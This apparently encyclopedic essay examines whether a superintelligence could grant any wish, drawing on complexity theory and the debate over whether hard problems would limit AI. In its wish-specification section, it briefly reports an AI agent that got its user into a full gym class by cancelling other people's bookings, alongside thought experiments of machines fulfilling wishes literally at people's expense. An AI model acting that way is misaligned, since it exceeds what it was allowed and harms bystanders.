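# Could a superintelligence grant any wish? Computational limits on achieving arbitrary goals

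## The wish-granting picture and how difficulty is measured

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. People who discuss what it could do often treat it as a genie that achieves whatever goal it is given. Whether that is a fair description depends partly on how hard goals are to reach. Computational complexity theory, a branch of mathematics, measures difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Some of its results hold for every possible machine, so they apply to a superintelligence even though none has been built.

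The idea of such a machine goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine". Good thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied the word used today, "superintelligence". In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This definition excludes IBM's Deep Blue, which was good only at chess. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such narrow systems, including pocket calculators, "savants".

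Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set an even higher bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner.

All these definitions compare the machine's ability with people's, not with what the task requires. Just as the best swimmer in the world cannot swim across the Pacific, a system that beats every human at some problem may still fail to solve it.

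### From the monkey's paw to the genie

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared automatic machines to wish-granting magic in a December 1959 lecture that *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant major returns from India with a talisman that grants three wishes to each of three owners. His friend takes it and wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where the friend's son works arrives to say that machinery has killed the son and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is sending £200 as consolation. The friend then wishes for his son to come back, and the son's ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to make the ghost go away.

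Wiener also gave an example from ordinary industry. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. He advised that if nobody can step in once a machine is running, its owners should first make certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

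Wiener returned to Jacobs's story in his book *God & Golem, Inc.*, where he wrote that magic is literal-minded and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of machines that learn. He limited this warning to cases where the magic or the machine produces a result at all. The paw in the story always grants the wish, but Wiener did not say that a machine would always succeed.

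Wiener also notes in the book that people usually get what they want through feedback, comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. He thought catastrophe becomes much more likely when nobody can inspect a machine's work until it reaches the final goal.

Bostrom gave the genie a more technical meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his scheme, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Ideally, a genie would follow the wisher's intentions rather than the exact words, and it might describe its planned actions before taking them. Arbital's entry *Task-directed AGI*, which covers the same type of system, adds that such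 a system can question its user before and during the job, provided it notices the ambiguity.

Bostrom's three types can more or less emulate one another, so they can ultimately achieve the same things. A plan that is hard for a genie to find is therefore just as hard for an oracle to produce.

The wish-granting picture is now common in public life, though rarely under that name. Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, told the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2026 that in a benign future AI and robots would "saturate human needs" (Euronews, 2026). In the Forum's transcript, he explains that "you won't be able to even think of something to ask the robot for". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in September 2026 that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most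 major diseases within next decade*. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), he promised in a video for prospective shareholders two months later that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade.

These promises are large but limited in scope. Musk was talking about goods and services, and Amodei about illness, and in his September version AI only helps. Musk came closest to promising that AI would grant any wish when he said of the household robots Tesla hopes to sell that "you can basically ask it to do anything you'd like".

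### Two assumptions

Here, a wish is a condition on outcomes that someone wants made true. Granting it means finding and carrying out a plan that makes it true. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to grant wishes in general relies on two separate premises.

The capability assumption is that enough intelligence can find and carry out a plan for any physically possible outcome. Bostrom came close to this in 2003, when he thought the first superintelligence might quite possibly be "able to bring about almost any possible outcome". He found it hard to think of a problem that it could not solve or at least help to solve, and expected its achievements to include molecular manufacturing, an end to ageing and disease, and the uploading of human minds to computers. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis described the machine in Bostrom's later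 book as "almost omnipotent".

Bostrom hedges his claims ("quite possibly", "almost", "at least help"), and other researchers would hedge more. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar list, including ageing, nanobots and uploaded brains, and say that AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to succeed at any of these. They write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and complexity theory both set limits. So the unrestricted assumption suggested by the word "genie" is stronger than anything Bostrom or the DeepMind group commits to.

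The specification assumption is that the wisher can state the wish so that satisfying the statement also satisfies the wish. This is the assumption that fails in "The Monkey's Paw". *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan (2026), gives an everyday example. If you ask a friend to get you coffee, the friend will pour a cup or buy one, but won't bring you a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, even though you didn't rule these out. The genie coefficient is a proposed measure of the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. Schneier and Raghavan complain that existing benchmarks measure only what AI can do.

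Bostrom warned that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". But he also suggested asking the superintelligence to work out what people meant by their requests, which would make clumsy wording less dangerous.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose a host wishes for a way to seat her dinner guests at three tables so that no two enemies share a table.

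Suppose first that this is all she cares about, so her statement is perfect. If the guest list is long enough and the feuds are complicated enough, no known method is sure to find an acceptable seating within the lifetimes of everyone involved, even when one exists. The specification assumption holds, but the capability assumption is in doubt.

If she had a machine that could find and carry out any plan, it could grant her wish by sending half the guests home. No two enemies would share a table, as she asked, but the evening would be ruined. In this case the capability assumption holds and the specification assumption fails.

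Something like the second dinner already happens with far weaker machines. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan mention an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an extreme case, a device that makes almost any stated outcome happen and that nobody can use safely.

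### Writing a wish as a test

To measure how hard a wish is to grant, we have to write it in a form a computer could work on. Let x be a candidate plan, and let W be a test that every plan either passes or fails. Granting the wish then means finding an x that passes W and carrying it out.

*Using computers to find a cure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone typing "cure cancer" into a very powerful optimisation program. The program does not recognise the command. The user must first give it a range of things to search through, in this case a simplified biochemical model of human cells and the chemicals that could be added to it, and a formula for scoring each result. The post suggests multiplying the fraction of the model's cancer cells that a chemical badly disrupts by the fraction of its healthy cells that the chemical leaves alone. If 95% of the cancer cells stop working and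 98% of the healthy ones keep working, the score is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. Setting a pass mark, say 0.9, turns the score into a test W(x). Because the test uses a model, a chemical that passes may still do nothing for a patient.

The dinner is easier to write down. A plan x is a list that gives each guest a table, and W(x) is "pass" if no pair of enemies has the same table. (Since every guest must appear on the list, this W also stops the machine from sending people home.)

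Complexity theorists distinguish between a problem and its instances. "Seat guests at three tables with enemies apart" is a problem, and Saturday's dinner, with its particular guests and feuds, is one instance of it. Almost nothing general follows from a single instance, because somebody may already know the right seating for Saturday. Theorists therefore study how the work grows with the size of the instance, usually written n, for a method that has to handle every instance. For the dinner, n can be the number of guests.

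### How the steps add up

With two tables instead of three, the host's problem is easy. She puts any guest at table one. All that guest's enemies must go to table two, their enemies must go back to table one, and so on until the chain of feuds runs out. Then she picks somebody who has no seat yet and starts again. Either everyone gets a seat, or two enemies land at the same table, in which case no valid seating exists. The method looks at each pair of guests about once. A hundred guests make 4,950 pairs, and for n guests the number of steps grows roughly as n².

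A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible". P is the set of yes-or-no problems that have polynomial-time methods, such as "can these guests sit at two tables?"

This method doesn't work with three tables, because seating a guest leaves each of their enemies two possible tables instead of one. The host can still try every arrangement, but for 100 guests and three tables the number of arrangements is 3¹⁰⁰, which has 48 digits.

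The number of steps grows in this way for any method that tries every possibility. If a plan consists of n yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite each of n people, there are 2ⁿ possible plans, and each extra decision doubles the number. The table compares a method that takes n³ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ, on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer.

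| n | n³ steps | Time for n³ | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds | 1,024 | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| 50 | 125,000 | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² seconds | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |

At n = 10, there is no practical difference between the two methods. At n = 50, the slower method still finishes too quickly for anyone to notice a delay, but by n = 100 it takes far too long to be useful.

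Faster machines help less than one might expect when a method needs 2ⁿ steps. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so another decade of the trend would multiply it by 10 billion. If all of that counted as raw speed, the method would take about two minutes at n = 100 but some 35,000 years at n = 133. The speed-up would raise the largest n solvable in a given time by only about 33. For the n³ method, it would allow inputs more than 2,000 times as large.

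A better method would push the limit further, and we would expect a superintelligence to be good at finding better methods. For the three-table dinner, the question is whether a polynomial-time method exists.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Nobody knows a fast way to solve every three-table dinner, but anyone can quickly check a proposed seating by looking for pairs of enemies at the same table. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems in which anyone given a suitable solution can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) Every problem in P is also in NP, because someone who can solve a problem quickly can check a "yes" by solving it.

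*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives another example. Suppose Mark Zuckerberg asks a Meta employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The employee can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but Fortnow says nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

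Restricting the problem to yes-or-no questions makes little difference for the dinner, even though the host wants a seating plan. Suppose she had a fast method that only told her whether a seating existed. She could put Anna at table one and ask whether the other guests could still be seated. If the answer was no, she would try table two, then table three. Once the answer was yes, she would leave Anna there and do the same with the next guest. For 100 guests, she would have a complete seating after at most 300 questions.

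Problems that look unrelated are often versions of each other. One example is the puzzle of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. It becomes a dinner seating problem if each country is a guest, each shared border is a feud and each colour is a table. Any seating that keeps enemies at separate tables then gives a valid colouring of the map. This kind of translation is called a reduction. It shows that a fast method for seating guests would also give a fast method for colouring maps, so the seating problem is at least as hard as the colouring problem.

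Every problem in NP, including the Facebook problem, reduces to map colouring. A problem with that property is called NP-hard, and a fast general method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The three-table dinner is also NP-hard, by the reduction above. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems that either all have fast general methods or all lack them, including finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

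P versus NP is the question of whether the two collections are the same, or in terms of wishes, whether every wish that can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It is still open. Fortnow believes the answer is no. If it were yes, he writes, some algorithm could find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack. That does not seem possible to him, though he notes that this is not a proof.

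A "yes" might also be of no practical use, since a polynomial can be enormous. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as polynomial, but the machine in the table would need 40,000 years to run it on an input of size two. It would be faster than a 2ⁿ method only on inputs larger than about 1,000, and at that size both would take around 10³⁰⁰ steps. Computer scientists use the term "galactic algorithm" for a method that is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur.

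### What "NP-hard" leaves open

It is tempting to read "NP-hard" as "impossible for large n", and that is wrong in several ways.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a given size, and the instances that actually come up may be much easier. At a real dinner, a guest with no more than two enemies is never a problem, because wherever everyone else sits, at least one of the three tables is free of those enemies. The host can set that guest aside and plan for the rest, which may leave others with only two remaining enemies, so she can set them aside as well. If feuds are rare, she can set everyone aside this way, then seat them in the reverse order and always find each guest a table free of enemies. Only a group of guests who each have three or more enemies within the group can cause trouble. Fortnow makes the general point that even if P and NP differ, existing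 programs and neural networks may work well on the problems people care about.

NP-hard problems need not take 2ⁿ steps either. Many theorists have worked from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture which implies that the time needed to solve some of these problems must grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among the recent outputs of AI systems. A method that took 2 to the power √n steps would be enough to refute it, even though that is slower than polynomial time. Such a method would need only 1,024 steps at n = 100 and would not reach the 40,000-year mark until n = 10,000.

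Another option is to accept an approximation, a solution guaranteed to be within a stated factor of the best one. Suppose a removal firm wants to load boxes into as few vans as possible, where each van can carry a fixed weight. This is NP-hard. But if the firm takes the boxes in any order and puts each into the first van with enough spare capacity, it never uses more than twice the minimum number of vans. Two vans cannot both end up half full or less, because the boxes in the later one would have fitted into the earlier one. So all the vans but one are more than half full, and no rearrangement could fit the same load into fewer than half as many. This method may not give a customer the fewest vans, but it would probably satisfy one who wished only for a reasonable bill.

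A lower bound is a firmer obstacle, because it is a proof that no method of a stated kind can use fewer than a given number of steps. In the game of guessing a number between one and a million from yes-or-no answers, nineteen answers can come out in only 2¹⁹, or 524,288, different ways. Some numbers must therefore share the same run of answers, and no questioner can be certain of telling them apart. Twenty questions are enough, and a superintelligence also needs twenty to be certain. It might do better by reading the other player's face, but the lower bound covers only methods that rely on the answers. For the three-table dinner, nobody has proved a lower bound that rules out polynomial methods. NP-hardness means that the dinner is as hard as anything in NP, but it doesn't establish how hard that is.

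### Wishes that are hard to check

Many wishes are not in NP as far as anyone knows, because even checking a proposed plan seems to take too long. A small change in wording can make a wish much harder to check. If the host asks for a seating at four tables, she can check the result in minutes. If she asks for the fewest tables possible and receives a seating at four, she also has to check that three would not be enough, and no one knows a quick way to do that for every guest list. A chess player who wishes for a move that wins whatever the opponent does has a similar problem. The move takes a second to write down, but checking it means going through the replies, the answers to those replies, and so on to the end of the game.

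Other wishes are hard to grant because they can't be tested by calculation. Fortnow thinks that an efficient algorithm for everything in NP would "optimize everything" and lead towards cures for diseases. It would find a chemical that passed the test in the biochemical model, if there was one. But the patient wants to be well in five years, and testing that requires treating a patient and waiting five years. Wiener worried about this kind of situation, where the result is not clear until the very end.

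The host presumably wanted her guests to have a good evening all along, and it is not obvious that anyone could write down W for that wish.

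## The argument that hard problems would keep a superintelligence weak

Many ordinary tasks, such as seating guests at a dinner, are NP-hard. Several writers have argued from such facts that a superintelligence would be much less powerful than its name suggests. Their critics reply that complexity theory has almost no bearing on what AI could achieve. The argument could establish either that a superintelligence could not do everything or that it could not do much more than people can, but the debate often proceeds without distinguishing these conclusions.

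### How its proponents make it

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, made this argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in about February 2014. He was arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, until something godlike exists almost at once. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he objects that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His main examples come from chemistry and biology, including protein folding. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet chemists still cannot exactly simulate systems with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations take about n² steps for a system of size n.

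Naam then supposes that designing a mind is an n² problem too. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could add only another 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so that all of them together would only double the first AI's intelligence.

These figures assume, though Naam does not say so, that each AI builds its successor from scratch. Suppose that building a mind of level L takes L² units of work, and that a team at level 1 did four units to build an AI at level 2. In the same time, the AI can do eight units. If it starts from scratch, eight units give a successor at level √8, or about 2.8, which is 40% higher, as in Naam's figures. Later generations approach level 4 but never pass it. If the AI instead adds to the existing design, the total is twelve units and the successor reaches √12, or about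 3.5. The next two generations reach 5.1 and 6.8, and each one after that gains about two more levels. Growth is steady in this version, so Naam is still right that there is no takeoff, but there is no upper limit on the level the AIs can reach.

Under other assumptions, the takeoff would still happen. The LessWrong post *the ai explosion might never happen* describes a loop in which better software does more software research, which produces better software. If the returns to that research are high enough, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even on fixed hardware, but if they are lower, progress slows. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

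Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, also argues against runaway growth. One of the six arguments in his paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is the "computational complexity" argument, which holds that even a machine that improves exponentially will fall behind on a problem whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially. No improvement helps with an undecidable problem, a yes-or-no problem for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that AI often gets round these with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he adds that heuristics have limits too, so there will be problems that a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well "even approximately".

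Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, wrote that theorists have proved some mathematical problems so complicated that they will always be challenging or impossible for computers. He concluded that people who work at that boundary "need never fear for lack of work". But a problem that no computer can solve may be beyond people too. The essayist Gwern, who quotes this passage in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, also points out that Myhrvold's own examples of AI success, chess and Go, are hard in the same sense. In March 2025, Myhrvold still put human-level AI "three to five miracles" away, according to The Letter Two's *Microsoft's First CTO Says AI Is 'Three to Five Miracles' Away* (2025). Twenty months later, an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, made with the help of the company's Claude model.

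The 2025 post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* applies the argument to everyday problems such as wedding seating, meeting schedules, exam timetables and packing a suitcase under a weight limit. It predicts that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with them. AI models give better answers when they think for longer, but the post notes that graphs of this effect use a logarithmic scale, so each further step along the axis multiplies the cost. If an answer costs one cent and every improvement doubles the price, twenty improvements bring it to about $10,000 and thirty to more than $10 million.

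The author's claim that the best answer requires exponential time is too strong. Nobody has proved it for any of these everyday problems, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theorists used to justify such claims, is now defunct.

### Gwern's chain of premises

None of these writers sets out every step between "many problems are hard" and "AI will be weak". Gwern fills in the gaps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
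2. Such tasks are solvable only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If that is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together.
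8. AI as a whole will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but calls each of the first five premises questionable or false. Some of the argument's supposed proponents would also reject its conclusion. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, with large effects on work. Naam thought digital minds were possible and would be "a big deal". They were arguing against an intelligence explosion, which this chain of premises turns into an argument that AI hardly matters.

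### Typical cases and good-enough answers

The first premise treats a task as hard if its worst case is hard. Gwern's evidence against this includes satisfiability, the problem of setting yes-or-no switches to meet a list of conditions. Satisfiability is NP-hard, and the number of ways to set 1.46 million switches has about 440,000 digits. Yet one planning program solved an airport-planning problem with that many switches and 142 million conditions, because the problem had enough structure for the program to avoid nearly all of the search.

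In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes "Optiland", a world where people get most of the benefits they would expect if P equalled NP, but encryption stays unbroken. He thinks AI has already brought us a long way toward it.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, gives two reasons not to generalise from such successes. Cryptographers deliberately build problems whose typical instances are hard, and internet security depends on their success. Experience is also biased, because people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless, so nobody counts these as failures of heuristics. Aaronson's *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* adds that asking for the optimal solution often leads to hard instances. This matters for wishes, since people wish for the best of something more often than for something adequate.

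Settling for an approximate solution helps, but this also has limits. Suppose the host has only two tables and too many feuds to keep all enemies apart, so she wants to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half of the pairs on average, and the best general method guarantees about 88% of the maximum. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for a family of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximation method. The release also included direct proofs for some of these problems, including the two-table one. So if P and NP differ, no superintelligence has a fast method that guarantees 90% of the maximum for every guest list.

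That supports Walsh's remark about the limits of heuristics, but only for the worst case. The same machine might well find a perfect seating plan for Saturday.

Good approximations also give one reason to expect less from a superintelligence. If a delivery firm's routes are already within 1% of the shortest possible, no amount of intelligence can shorten them by more than 1%. When fast methods come close to the best answer, an NP-hard problem doesn't stop a superintelligence, but it leaves little room to do better than people do now.

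Gwern's other way around a hard problem is to change it. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can do its job if somebody paints lines on the floor. A commenter on the 2025 post similarly argues that nobody packs a suitcase by computing the optimal selection, because a traveller can leave something behind or buy another bag. This works when the wisher doesn't mind the change, unlike when the machine sent half the dinner guests home. Substituting an easier task therefore helps a genie only if it can tell which substitutes the wisher would accept.

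### What nobody has proved

The second premise, that hard tasks are solvable only when small, needs correcting. Gwern's version covers every task "in NP or higher", but NP includes all the easy problems in P, such as alphabetizing a list of names. The premise makes sense only for NP-hard problems, and even there it assumes that P and NP differ.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. On 28 November 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI would soon settle the question. It quoted Aaronson's feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". In June, Fortnow had not expected a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines.

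Theorists have still proved very little about how difficult these problems are. One way to measure a problem's difficulty is to count the gates, or elementary logical operations, in the smallest circuit that solves it. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that the best lower bounds proved for general circuits and explicit problems are only slightly above three gates per input. An exponential method needs vastly more gates, but no one has proved that a far smaller circuit couldn't do the same job.

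Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that NP-hard problems need 2ⁿ steps. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proofs rule out polynomial-size circuits for a quantity called the permanent. The lower bounds they establish grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates, and nobody knows where the true minimum falls between that and the lower bounds.

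### What a million-fold speed-up buys

The argument that hard problems would limit a superintelligence is strongest when the best available method actually takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n. A million is about 2²⁰, so a machine a million times faster can raise n by only about 20. The table shows what the same speed-up does for methods with other growth rates, assuming the old machine could just manage n = 100 in each case.

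| Steps the method takes | Largest n before | Largest n after |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 to the power √n | 100 | about 900 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 100 | about 245 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | about 120 |
| n! (trying every order of n things) | 100 | 102 |

Gwern overlooks the lower rows of this table in replying to the third premise. He first discusses constant factors, the differences in running time that complexity theory ignores, which can be decisive at practical sizes. In 1993, the computer scientist Donald Knuth tested a theoretically superior data structure on networks of 128 points and found it 30–60% slower than a simpler one. Gwern then argues that careful programming and special-purpose chips can make a program many times faster, and that an agent that does this can increase the size of its inputs "several times". A thousand-fold gain allows inputs ten times as large for the n³ method, but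 adds only about ten to n for the 2ⁿ method. To get from n = 100 to n = 200 with the 2ⁿ method, a machine would have to become about 10³⁰ times faster.

Buying more hardware is limited by the same arithmetic, and so is copying the AI, which is Gwern's answer to the seventh premise. A million copies could draw up timetables for a million schools at once. That might transform the economy, but no school would get a better timetable than a single copy could produce. If the million copies worked together on one 2ⁿ search, they would raise n by the same 20. Hardware also doesn't separate AI from people very clearly, because people have computers too, and an AI that rents the same data centre as its human rivals gets no advantage from the machines in it.

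But an extra 20 may be enough to decide a contest. If winning depends on solving a problem of size 110, a machine that can handle sizes up to 120 will beat one limited to 100. If the problem has size 200, neither machine can solve it by this method. How much the extra 20 matters therefore depends on the sizes of the problems people want solved, not just on the growth rate.

A better method can change how fast the number of steps grows with problem size n. A machine that can perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps can solve problems up to n = 100 with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. If someone finds a method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps, the same machine can reach about n = 727. Intelligence matters most in finding methods, so a superintelligence could gain much more from finding better ones than from buying chips.

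The history of matrix multiplication shows how much better algorithms can help and where the improvement stops. An n-by-n matrix is a square grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two of them takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n to the power 2.81. In October 2026, an OpenAI machine proved that the exponent can come down to 9/4. At n = 10,000, the difference between n³ and n to the power 9/4 is a factor of a thousand, ignoring constants. In November, the same machine proved a matching lower bound, which means that no method can have a smaller exponent, however intelligent its inventor. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was even more shocked by the lower bound than by learning the exact exponent.

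The constants matter in practice. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results OpenAI released in October, although he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas behind them.

### Small leads that grow

The fourth and fifth premises are claims about how much small differences matter in practice, not about mathematics, and Gwern easily finds exceptions. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company whose profit margin is a few percent would gain a great deal by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. Some advantages also compound. A fund that earns 5% a year turns £100 into about £1,150 over 50 years, while one that earns 6% turns it into about £1,840.

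These examples show that small leads can have large consequences. That is all Gwern needs to show that hard problems wouldn't necessarily keep a superintelligence weak, but it isn't enough to predict that AI's leads will be decisive. An advantage must last to compound, and competitors may copy the better method. The shipping company also can't repeat its gain, because once it removes the last 2% of waste, there is none left to remove.

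Gwern also uses animal brains to argue that diminishing returns can still add up to a large difference in ability. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Each additional neuron seems to have added less ability than the one before, yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as cats, went to the Moon. But humans also had the help of language and several thousand years of accumulated knowledge, so the comparison is a poor guide to what more computing power would do by itself.

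On diminishing returns, Walsh notes that if each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, AI will never get beyond double its original intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replies to Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He argues that diminishing gains need not have a ceiling, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. That is true, but the sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. An AI that improved on this pattern would never stop getting better, but its gains would eventually become too small to notice.

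### "Not omnipotent" and "not much stronger than humans"

Both sides accept that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Gwern's essay concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". When a reader raised the essay under the 2025 post, the post's author mostly agreed with it, said this was basically the intended point, and called complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances". Yampolskiy agrees with Walsh that undecidable problems will stay undecidable. These limits refute the unrestricted capability assumption if some physically possible outcome depends on solving a problem that a superintelligence cannot solve.

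A superintelligence could still be much stronger than people, because people may be far below a limit that applies to every machine. Aaronson argues in his 2017 survey that if P and NP differ, the limit plausibly applies to brains as well as computers, so it gives people no protection. Robots that wanted to defeat humanity would need only better heuristics than the imperfect ones evolution gave us, not fast methods for every NP problem.

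Aaronson's point settles the matter for contests against people, such as the robot uprisings he was writing about, but it doesn't carry over to wishes in general, because most wishes are not contests. A patient who wants a cure gains nothing from an AI with better heuristics than a doctor's if those heuristics still aren't good enough to find one.

The first part of Yampolskiy's reply to the complexity argument is sound. He writes that superintelligence has never required deciding undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He then claims that most of the limits disappear on other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers and perhaps "hypercomputers", hypothetical devices that could compute what no ordinary computer can. Nobody has built a hypercomputer or knows whether physics allows one. Aaronson warns in a standing notice at the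 top of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every answer in parallel. For a search with no structure to exploit, the best possible quantum method takes about 2 to the power n/2 steps. That doubles the n within reach, which is far better than adding 20, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

Yampolskiy had earlier gone too far in the opposite direction. In a 2015 paper that he quotes in his reply, he wrote that if P and NP differ, better solutions to some classes of problems will come only from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. The 88% method is a counterexample, because mathematicians improved on tossing a coin for each dinner guest by thinking of a better algorithm.

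The LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes furthest in dismissing this argument, claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human ability. It argues that a superintelligence could exploit a regularity in the instance it faces, accept an approximation, or avoid the problem altogether. These are all real possibilities, but the post is wrong to treat them as always available. Aaronson observes that most of the problems in P that people care about have methods taking about n, n² or n³ steps, while most of those outside P take exponential time by any known method. There are exceptions, but an engineer who ignored this pattern would waste a lot of effort.

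In the comments, the quick takes' author concedes that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some cryptographic algorithms, but asks why this would matter if it could take the owner and the computer apart atom by atom. This reply assumes a machine that can disassemble things at will, which is the sort of power the capability assumption is supposed to justify. The author admits that developing such a machine might require solving an intractable problem. As weak evidence that it wouldn't, the author notes that people designed engines and computer chips without trying every possible design, while evolution never produced either in billions of years of trial and error. These successes show that some enormous searches have shortcuts, but they don't provide a general way to tell in advance which wishes have one.

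## Wishing for the best route

A salesman has to visit every city on a list once and return home, and he wishes for the shortest route. This is the travelling salesman problem. It is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every list of cities would also give a fast way to solve every three-table dinner problem. People have nevertheless found routes for some lists of tens of thousands of cities and proved that they are the shortest.

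### Discarding tours in bulk

There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours of 20 cities. A tour is a loop, so it can start at any city, and the other 19 can follow in 19! orders. This counts each loop twice, once in each direction, so the number of distinct tours is 19!/2. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would take nearly two years to check them all.

In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp, and separately Richard Bellman, published a method that takes only about n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, or less than half a second on the same computer. Suppose the salesman started in London, has visited Paris and Lyon in either order, and is now in Milan. The rest of his trip depends only on which cities he has visited and where he is, so the method keeps the shorter of the two routes to Milan and discards the other. With 16 cities still to visit, that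 one comparison eliminates 16!, or about 21 trillion, complete tours.

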